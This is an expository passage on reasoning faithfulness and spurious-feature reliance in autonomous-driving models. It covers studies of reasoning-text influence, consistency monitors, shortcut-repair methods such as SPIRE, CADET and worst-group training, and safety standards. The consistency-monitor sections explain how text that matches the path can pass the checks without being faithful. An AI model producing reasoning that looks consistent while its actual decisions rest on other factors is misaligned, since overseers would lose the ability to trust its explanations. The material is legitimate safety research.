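A reason can match the path and still name an object that had no influence on it. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether models can tell which objects matter to the car's behaviour. They sorted the visible objects in 850 nuScenes scenes into three groups:

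- An *active* object affects the car now, such as a green light that allows it to proceed. Removing it from the previous two seconds would change the car's current speed, acceleration or heading.
- A *dormant* object has no effect yet but could have one within half a second, such as a pedestrian who is waiting beside a crosswalk and might step out.
- A *distractor* is visible but has no plausible way to affect the car, such as a van parked well out of the way.

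From these groups, the researchers produced 7,285 questions, including what the car would have done if the light had been red. They tested ten driving VLAs and three general-purpose models. The general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, at 70.6 per cent, and the best driving VLA scored 69.3 per cent. Guessing would score 45.8 per cent. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9 per cent. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may have lowered some models' scores.

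Across the 13 models, those that answered more accurately did not plan noticeably better paths (the correlation between answer accuracy and path error was −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so this is weak evidence that there is no link. It also doesn't show whether the text affects the path within any one model.

Chembu and colleagues tested that separately, in one scene where the car was accelerating through a green light. They replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with five alternatives: caution for a pedestrian, emergency braking, accelerating, turning left and turning right. None of them measurably changed the model's path, even when they also hid the images and the car's recent motion. This result seems to contradict the two studies that found an effect in the same model.

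| Study | Scenes | Change to the text | Measurement | Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manalu and colleagues | 349 recorded events | Decision in the model's own reason | Distance between paths, minus paraphrase effect | 0.48 to 0.64 m on average |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Two empty simulated roads | Whole reason | Change in distance planned over 2 seconds | 0.33 to 0.39 m shorter with a false obstacle |
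| Chembu and colleagues | One recorded scene | Whole reason | Visual comparison of plotted paths | None |

The text can have an effect on average over hundreds of events and still have none in many of them, so a single scene cannot rule out an average effect. Half a metre would also be hard to see on a plot of a long path. The green light and open road were strong evidence against braking or turning, and may have outweighed the false text.

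That last explanation doesn't cover the tests without images or recent motion, when the model had little besides the text to rely on. The complete lack of response in those tests could also mean that the replacement text never reached the part of the model that generates the path. The other two studies are therefore better evidence about Alpamayo-1.5, and its text probably does have some influence. Deleting the text, though, left the path almost unchanged in both the KAIST experiment and this one.

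### A changed reason as a warning

A sudden change in the stated reason may signal trouble, even if the reason doesn't control the path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 driving scenes, then repeated each one with eight kinds of image damage, including noise, darkness and fog. The stated reason changed in about a third of the 15,968 damaged versions. When it did, the path deviated 5.3 times as far from the original as when the reason stayed the same.

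The reported deviations, 21.8 and 4.1 metres, are easy to misread because each combines the differences at all 64 points of the path. The formula adds the squares of these differences and takes the square root. Dividing by eight, the square root of 64, gives typical deviations of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point.

A change in the path doesn't necessarily make it worse. Darkness changed 39 per cent of the reasons but increased the average error, measured against the human driver's path, by only 0.05 metres. Chance may also contribute to the 5.3-fold difference. The model uses random numbers both to choose words and to generate the path, so changing the length of the text may change the random numbers used for the path, even with a fixed seed.

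A changed reason was a more reliable warning of large deviations when the image damage was mild. It flagged 78.7 per cent of them under light noise and 63.3 per cent under severe noise, while the false alarm rate among the other cases rose from 4.1 to 27.1 per cent. The text gave no other warning, since the model wrote phrases such as "the lane ahead is clear" as confidently for damaged images as for clean ones.

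Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe the link between changes in the text and changes in the path as a correlation, because damaged images could alter each separately. A change in the text could still serve as an alarm even if neither causes the other, but detecting it this way requires a clean image for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have. The researchers suggest comparing the text from one moment to the next instead, but haven't tested this yet.

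### Checking the text against the path

Another kind of alarm compares the text with the path it accompanies. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the text and the planned path and asked it to score how well they matched. Given only the path's coordinates, the best version, which used Claude Opus 5.5, caught 18 of the 26 mismatches among the 100 reliable texts but also flagged 15 of the 74 matching pairs. Given the path's position relative to the lane, it caught 21 mismatches and wrongly flagged only 4 matching pairs, which shows that the shape of the road can make many matching pairs look mismatched when the model has only coordinates.

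Mismatches were a useful safety warning. Human reviewers judged 7 of the 26 mismatched paths unsafe (27 per cent), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3 per cent). The best monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, more than the researchers' simple monitors that did not use text, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, 5 matched their text, so even a perfect check for mismatches would have missed them.

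A monitor like this isn't ready for the road. It works only if the text is reliable. People had to judge that by hand, and a third of the original 150 texts were unreliable. Speed is also a problem, because the driving model plans ten times a second and one language model took 3.75 seconds per check. A faster one took about a tenth of a second but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Tang and colleagues describe some driving models that learn from written reasoning during training, then shorten it or leave it out on the road to save time, which would leave a monitor little to check.

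### Training text and path to agree

Developers can also reward a model during training when its path fits its text, as they did with Alpamayo-1.5. In the KAIST experiment, contradicting the stated decision moved Alpamayo-1.5's path by 0.60 metres and Alpamayo-R1's by 0.10. The reward may explain the difference, but Nguyen and colleagues note that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

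In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning. On 200 scenes, they compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning and found that its path often improved while its reasoning text stayed the same or got worse.

They then trained a planner to write a scene description, a justification and a decision before producing its path. A second model, Pinocchio, makes five checks: whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They rewarded the planner for each check it passed and for staying close to the human driver's path.

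On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links held for Pinocchio in 61.4 per cent of cases, compared with 43.4 per cent for a planner rewarded only for its path and 57.5 per cent for one rewarded for reasoning like that of the training examples. Pinocchio's paths were slightly less accurate, with an average error of 4.32 metres, compared with 4.17 for the planner rewarded only for its path. Google's Gemini both judged the results and supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio, so Pinocchio may partly have learned to produce outputs that Gemini rates highly.

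Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The new planner responded appropriately in both its text and its path in 7.6 per cent of the scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo-1.5. That difference, about five scenes against three, could easily be chance. Both models failed in more than 90 per cent of the scenes.

Rewarding agreement may have other drawbacks. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points lower on CausalDriveBench than Cosmos-Reason-2, the model it was built from. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward discouraged reasoning that didn't fit ordinary driving. This is only a hypothesis, because the three models they compared also differ in other ways.

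*CRoS* (2026) reports that language models corrected themselves less often when training rewarded their reasoning for influencing the answer. One way to measure this influence is to insert an error into the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. A planner trained with a similar reward might follow mistaken written reasoning even when the images clearly show a pedestrian.

### Consistent, faithful and still wrong

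Foutter and colleagues prove that, under their definition, passing all five consistency checks is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be faithful. A model could pass them by calculating the path directly from the images and the car's speed, and separately writing text that fits. ORION came close to this in the simulator, where its text and actions usually agreed although the meaning of the text had no effect on the actions.

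Faithful text can also describe a shortcut. Suppose a planner has learned to slow down for cones instead of workers. It writes "slow down for the cones", and changing that text changes the path. Erasing the cones from the images changes both the text and the path, so the planner would pass every test of faithfulness described here. When it meets a worker with no cones nearby, it writes "road clear, keep speed" and keeps its speed. A consistency monitor raises no alarm because the text matches the path.

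CausalDriveBench suggests that driving models have trouble recognising irrelevant objects. On average, the driving VLAs were 6.8 percentage points less accurate on questions about distractors than on questions about active objects, while the general-purpose models were 6.5 points more accurate on distractors. Chembu and colleagues conclude that training for driving makes models more likely to treat a noticeable but irrelevant object as a cause.

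Faithful text would still make the cone shortcut easier to find. But "slow down for the cones" sounds sensible on its own, so an engineer would need a separate record of who was on the road, from another detector or a human reviewer, to see what was wrong with it.

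## What reduces reliance on spurious features

Reading "slow down for the cones" in a planner's output gives an engineer a useful clue but doesn't change how the planner drives. Someone has to decide that cones are the wrong reason to slow down, change the data, the training or the rest of the system, and test again. The new test often shows the change only partly worked.

### Rackets without people

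Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) followed all of these steps with a method called SPIRE, described in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*. They used COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs in which 99 per cent of pictures with a tennis racket also show a person. Their classifier recognised the racket in 86.6 per cent of pictures that included a person, but in only 41.2 per cent of those that didn't.

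SPIRE explains a classifier's behaviour by repeating a counterfactual test over many images and summarising the results as one number. Hiding the people in pictures of people with rackets changed the classifier's answer about the racket 63 per cent of the time. In one picture, a saliency map suggested that the person didn't matter, but the classifier missed the racket once the person was hidden.

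The same test, run on about 2,700 pairs of objects, found 29 in which hiding the second object changed the answer about the first at least 40 per cent of the time. Nobody had to suspect a particular pair beforehand, but the search covers only objects that people have outlined in the images. A person also has to judge each result, because some developers might accept a pair such as a fork and a dining table, one of the 29, as reasonable context.

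An audit of the data would have missed some of these pairs. People appear in 54 per cent of the pictures with a toothbrush and in 54 per cent of all pictures, so the two are unrelated in the data, yet the classifier relied on people to recognise toothbrushes. Conversely, in a controlled experiment with 13 pairs, the researchers made the objects in each pair strongly correlated, but for five pairs the classifier hardly used the correlation.

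SPIRE repairs a classifier that relies on one object to detect another by adding edited images to the training set until the first object no longer predicts the second. Suppose the set has 90 images with a person and a racket, 10 with only a person, 10 with only a racket and 90 with neither. Adding 80 edited images to each of the two small groups brings all four groups to 90, so people are equally common with and without rackets.

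The edits can create a new shortcut. If SPIRE used grey boxes to cover only people, every box would be in a picture with a racket, and the classifier could learn to rely on the boxes. SPIRE therefore covers rackets as often as people, so half of the pictures with a box contain a racket.

The table gives average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the repair. The balanced scores weight real, unedited images so that the presence of the second object does not help predict the first.

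| Task | Ordinary test, before | Ordinary test, after | Balanced test, before | Balanced test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the 29 pairs | 64.1 | 63.7 | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| Runway or street | 95.0 | 92.8 | 48.9 | 83.2 |

The runway classifier had relied on aeroplanes. The repair removed most of that reliance, but performance on ordinary images fell by about 2 points. Repairing many shortcuts at once was much less effective. Across the 29 pairs, the gap in detection between pictures with and without the second object shrank by 14 per cent on average. The repaired classifier also improved from 38.9 to 41.3 on a separate collection of objects in unusual combinations, so the gain extended beyond COCO.

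### Training for the worst group

If a developer has labels for the spurious feature, training can take account of it without edited images. Worst-group training sorts the images into groups, such as workers with cones and workers without, and minimises the error of whichever group does worst, instead of the average error:

min over θ of max over g of (1/N_g) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the N_g images in group g. In the first roadworks example, the cone detector had an average error of 1.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for the detector that examined the figure. But the cone detector gets every frame wrong in two groups, the 50 frames with a worker but no cones and the 100 with cones but no worker, so its worst-group error is 100 per cent. If the other detector's errors are spread evenly, its worst-group error is 2 per cent, so this training would select that detector.

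The method can fail if a large network memorises the 50 exceptional workers. The network's training error then falls to zero in every group, even though it still relies on cones for everyone else. Delzer and Bender explain that developers make memorising harder by combining worst-group training with a strong penalty on large weights and by stopping training early.

Last-layer retraining takes less computation. It assumes that the network already detects the right feature but gives it too little weight. The developer keeps the earlier layers and retrains only the last one, on a small set in which every group is the same size. In the pedestrian example, the crosswalk had a weight of 2.94 and body shape 2.20. On a balanced set, a crosswalk is as common without a pedestrian as with one, so its weight falls to ln(0.5/0.5), or zero, and the network classifies every case by body shape. However,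 accuracy drops from 95 to 90 per cent on roads where crosswalks still accompany 95 per cent of pedestrians.

Delzer and Bender compared these two methods with three that use explanation methods. Two of them start from a concept direction, like the one that TCAV measures for a hospital tag. P-ClArC removes that direction from the network's internal numbers, and RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it. The third is CFKD, the repair method mentioned earlier, in which a teacher checks edited images that switch the classifier's answer. If the edit has not changed the right answer, the image joins the training data with its original label. The table averages each method's results over nine versions of five datasets, using correct group labels for every method that needs them.

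| Method | Needs labels for the shortcut | Average accuracy across groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Worst-group training | Yes | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | Yes | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | Yes | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | No, but needs a teacher | 84.1% | 63.4% |

This is some of the best evidence that explanation methods can help repair models, but the comparison favours them. Bender helped develop CFKD, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. In eight of the nine versions, last-layer retraining had only 32 images. On the ninth, medical images of follicles, it had 372 and scored 82.7 per cent, close to CFKD's 83.9. CFKD also failed on one version of the tissue images, where average accuracy stayed at 75.4 per cent and accuracy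 in the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2.

All these methods have settings that are hard to choose when rare groups contain few images. Developers choose the settings by checking accuracy on images held back from training. Most versions of the small datasets had only two such images in each rare group, so the measured accuracy for a rare group could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. A fleet records far more images, but workers without cones may be just as scarce among the labelled ones.

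Worst-group training and last-layer retraining both need images of workers without cones. If the recordings contain none, edited images could supply them, provided that the generator can remove the cones without also removing the worker.

### Hiding the background

Developers who suspect that a model relies on the background can hide it during training without identifying a particular shortcut. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, cite earlier image experiments in which masking the background improved accuracy under distribution shift. They adapted the idea for robot arms by leaving the background visible and training each robot's model to focus its attention on a mask of the relevant objects and the arm. The robot doesn't need the mask after training.

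They then scattered unrelated objects on the table in simulation. On four of their eight tasks, π0.5, a widely used model, succeeded on average in 54 per cent of attempts after ordinary training and 81 per cent after training with masks. Without the extra objects, the rates were 88 and 92 per cent, so the masks did not reduce performance in familiar scenes. The model's attention also matched human-drawn masks far better, but this is weaker evidence because training had rewarded that match.

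Masking still requires someone to decide what is relevant. In this case, annotators selected the objects in the first frame of each recording, and software tracked them through the rest. Deciding this is harder on a road, where a shadow between parked cars or a ball rolling off a pavement may matter more than anything in the lane. Masking also has no effect on shortcuts on the object itself, such as algae on a traffic sign. Removing the background also reduces accuracy, as the tests of objects on plain backgrounds showed.

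A network that can no longer use one shortcut may use the next easiest. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) tested this with pictures of cars that had two planted shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Several methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other. Developers therefore need to test a repaired network for other shortcuts as well as the targeted one. For example, retraining a detector to ignore cones could make it depend more on reflective vests. It would then make errors on crews without vests instead of crews without cones.

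### Remedies for planners

One way to discourage a planner from copying its own past motion is to hide that motion some of the time during training. If it were always hidden, the planner would lack the car's speed, which it needs, and could still infer past motion from a series of images. Huang and colleagues mention ChauffeurNet, an early planner from Waymo, whose developers randomly dropped the car's past motion during training. Guo and colleagues describe two later planners, PLUTO and PlanTF, whose training hides ego status or removes the vehicle ahead.

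When past motion is missing, the planner can lower its error only by using other information, such as the red light. But it may still ignore the red light when past motion is available again. The developer must also identify the shortcut in advance, which is fairly easy for ego status and much harder for a building façade.

Human gaze offers guidance without a named shortcut. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded where people looked while they drove in the CARLA simulator. They turned the gaze points into a soft mask over each image and trained a planner to minimise

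imitation loss + λ · (mismatch between the network's activity and the gaze mask)

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The planner needs no eye tracker once it has been trained.

In Atari games, gaze guidance raised scores by 13 per cent on average over plain imitation. The gain was 27 per cent when the previous move was printed on the screen, as in the experiment by de Haan and colleagues. The larger gain suggests the method reduces reliance on a misleading cue, since players have no reason to look at the printed move.

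The gain in driving was smaller. With 71 minutes of recordings, gaze guidance improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent with new combinations of weather and light. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained one planner per method and tested it on 40 routes of each kind, so some of the difference may be due to chance. They also say the method does not address the copying of past actions, because gaze shows which part of an image matters but not which moment.

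Huang and colleagues blame causal confusion mainly on noise in the human paths, so their training replaces points on the human path with the nearest points on the lane's centreline, if these are close enough. It also teaches the planner to choose a lane explicitly, and penalises any path that would overlap with the predicted position of another road user. The table gives the average success rate on simulated merging and overtaking as they added each part.

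| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.9% |
| With centrelines | 25.4% |
| With centrelines and lane choice | 34.1% |
| With all three parts | 54.2% |
| All three parts, no imitation | 33.4% |

On the full Bench2Drive test, the complete method scored 78.08, compared with 42.35 for VAD, a planner of similar design. But the comfort score, which is based on how smoothly the car accelerates and turns, fell from 46.0 to 12.4, the lowest reported in the comparison.

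Huang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better causal modelling. Their experiment shows that the planner drives better but doesn't establish why, since a collision penalty would help even a planner with no causal confusion. To show that the planner relies less on irrelevant features, they would need to test whether removing those features still changes its path. They also acknowledge that their training depends on accurate perception. If the perception model misses a worker, the collision penalty can't teach the planner to avoid that worker.

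### Comparing influence with physics

CADET, a method from Guo and colleagues, measures this kind of reliance in an already-trained planner. It works on planners that keep a separate internal entry for each object they perceive. The method removes one entry at a time, reruns the planning step and measures how far the planned path shifts. It then divides each shift by the largest one in that frame to give an influence score between 0 and 1.

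Influence alone can't reveal a shortcut, because a good planner should respond strongly to the car ahead. CADET therefore also estimates whether the object could physically affect the car, using its position, speed and type. A vehicle in the car's path gets a high plausibility, and a mailbox well off the road gets almost none. In simplified form, the score is

score = influence × (1 − plausibility)

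CADET flags an object if the score is above 0.5, and never flags one with a plausibility of 0.6 or more. (The full version raises the score if an object's influence varies between conditions such as day and night.)

Real recordings have no labels for the shortcuts a planner has learned, so Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner with two planted shortcuts. The planner brakes for mailboxes in all weather and for billboards only when it is sunny. The table applies the formula to the average values for four kinds of object.

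| Object | Influence | Plausibility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in or entering the path | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The billboard's average score is low because billboards don't affect the planner's output in two thirds of the scenes. In a sunny scene, the score can be high enough to flag the billboard.

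The researchers measured success with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged objects that were real shortcuts) and recall (the share of real shortcuts that the method flagged):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

CADET had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.89, for an F1 of 0.92. Flagging objects by influence alone had slightly higher recall (0.92) but a precision of only 0.34, because it also flagged vehicles that the planner was right to respond to. Its F1 was 0.50. A method that looked for influence varying with the weather scored 0.14. It could not find the mailbox shortcut, which was the same in all weather.

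These scenes suit CADET well because both planted shortcuts are objects beside the road that are easy to rule out on physical grounds. With three other versions of the artificial planner, F1 ranged from 0.61 to 0.96 and was lowest where the planner relied only weakly on the shortcuts.

Guo and colleagues then examined SparseDrive, a real end-to-end planner, on 81 frames from nuScenes. Removing a physically relevant object changed the path by 0.046 on average, or roughly 5 per cent. Removing an irrelevant one changed it by 0.005, so relevant objects had about 9.5 times as much influence. Removing the most influential irrelevant object in each frame changed the path by 0.048 on average, about as much as removing a typical relevant one.

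The researchers describe this as occasionally severe reliance on spurious features, but comparing the largest influence with the average exaggerates it. A frame has around 50 objects, most of them irrelevant, and the largest of dozens of small effects will usually be well above their average. CADET also scales influence so that some object in every frame has a value of 1, even if removing it barely moves the path. On an otherwise empty road, the method can therefore flag a harmless parked car.

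CADET can also hide flagged objects from the planner while the car is driving. On the nuScenes frames, this moved the planned path slightly further from the human one, from an average of 0.89 metres to 0.96, and raised the collision rate from 0 to 0.08 per cent. Guo and colleagues argue that distance from the human path can't show whether a planner has changed what it relies on. That is consistent with the experiments on blank cameras, but the small change could also mean that the hidden objects had little effect on the plan. They plan to run closed-loop tests, which could help show which explanation is right.

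### When the physics check gets the wrong facts

The physics check uses the output of the planner's own detector, although it does not use the planner's training data. If the detector misses a worker entirely, CADET has no entry to remove, so it reports nothing for that worker.

A hesitant detection could be worse. CADET calculates plausibility as

plausibility = detection confidence × physical relevance × class weight

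where physical relevance is the larger of two numbers, one for overlap with the car's path and one for how soon a collision would occur. Suppose a worker stands directly in the car's path, so physical relevance is 1, and the class weight is also 1. The worker has no cones nearby, so the detector's confidence is only 0.4. Plausibility is then 0.4. If the planner is rightly braking for the worker, influence is 1 and the score is 0.6, which is high enough for CADET to flag the worker as spurious. With the hiding step switched on, the car would plan as if nobody were there.

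Guo and colleagues added random errors to positions, speeds and confidence in the artificial scenes, and F1 stayed at 0.90 or above. But a detector that relies on a shortcut makes the same error every time it processes a certain kind of scene, and random noise doesn't reproduce that pattern. Using CADET as an audit, with a person checking what it flags, would be safer than letting it hide objects on the road.

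Physics also doesn't fully determine what should affect a driver. A stopped school bus on the far side of the road can't hit the car, so its plausibility is close to zero, but the law may require the car to stop for it. CADET could flag that correct response as a shortcut. It could also miss the cone shortcut, because cones at the edge of the lane are close enough to the car's path to be physically relevant.

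### Protection without understanding the model

Some safety measures work without anyone knowing which features a model uses. The most familiar is to combine different types of sensor. Radar and lidar measure distance directly and still work in the dark, so they can detect a person whom a camera can't make out. But a second sensor does not necessarily protect against a shared shortcut. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 5 per cent of workers. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same worker only 0.25 per cent of the time. If both learned from the same recordings that workers stand near cones, they could miss the same 5 per cent, and the second detector would catch none of the workers the first one missed.

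A simple rule that brakes for any solid object in the car's path avoids relying on spurious features, because it doesn't need to recognise the object. It still needs a correct estimate of where the object is going. Uber's test car in Tempe detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the crash, but its software predicted the wrong path for her.

A runtime monitor watches the model while the car is driving and raises an alarm if something looks unusual. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) builds one from saliency maps. It makes a map for each camera frame and reduces it to a single number, such as how much the map has changed since the previous frame. It raises an alarm when that number exceeds the 95th percentile for normal driving. Nobody has to interpret the maps, and they don't have to be faithful explanations, as long as they look different before a failure.

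The researchers tested the monitor on a steering network in a simulator, where bad weather, poor light or deliberate faults in the network caused 349 failures. The best version warned of 99 per cent of the failures, up to three seconds ahead. An older monitor that examined only the camera images caught 86 per cent. The gap was widest for faulty networks in good weather, where the older monitor caught 74 per cent of failures and ThirdEye caught all of them. The images in those cases looked normal, so the saliency maps must have contained information about the network that the images did not.

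The main drawback is false alarms. Only 44 per cent of the best version's alarms came before a failure, even in tests where failures were common. The threshold allows false alarms in 5 per cent of normal driving. At one check per second, that would be about 180 an hour, far too many for a car that has to stop or call for help each time. The test also covered only lane keeping on a simulated track. A detector that misses a worker because there are no cones may produce the same map as it does for any empty road, in which case the monitor would not raise an alarm.

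Restricting where and when a car may drive requires even less knowledge of the model. After its closed-lane incidents, Waymo took its cars off freeways without first having to establish which part of the software was at fault. Speed limits also help, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 33 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, but only about 8 metres from 10, so a late detection is less likely to end in a crash at the lower speed. However, restrictions make the service less useful, and they work only for conditions the developer can define and the car can recognise. For example, a developer can exclude freeways or heavy snow, but not streets where a crew has forgotten its cones.

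### What the safety standards ask for

Three standards deal with errors of this kind. ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, such as when a detector misses workers who have no cones near them. Developers who follow the standard look for conditions that trigger such hazards, reduce the risk from the known conditions, and provide evidence that the remaining risk, including from unknown conditions, is acceptably low. Stocco and colleagues present runtime monitoring as one response to the standard's 2019 preliminary version.

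ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it must set safety requirements for the AI component, control how they collect and check their data, test the component, document a safety argument, and monitor the component after release. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the whole automated vehicle. Developers who follow it must write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. They must also collect data from road use that could show an assumption in the argument to be false.

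None of the three requires a saliency map or a written reason for each decision, or treats either as sufficient proof of safety. ISO/PAS 8800 discusses explainability as one of several properties that can matter for an AI component. A developer can include explanations in a safety case as supporting evidence, but has to show that they support the specific claim. If the claim is that a detector does not depend on cones, saliency maps that highlight the workers would be weak evidence. Erasing the cones from a thousand frames and reporting how many workers the detector then missed would be much stronger evidence.
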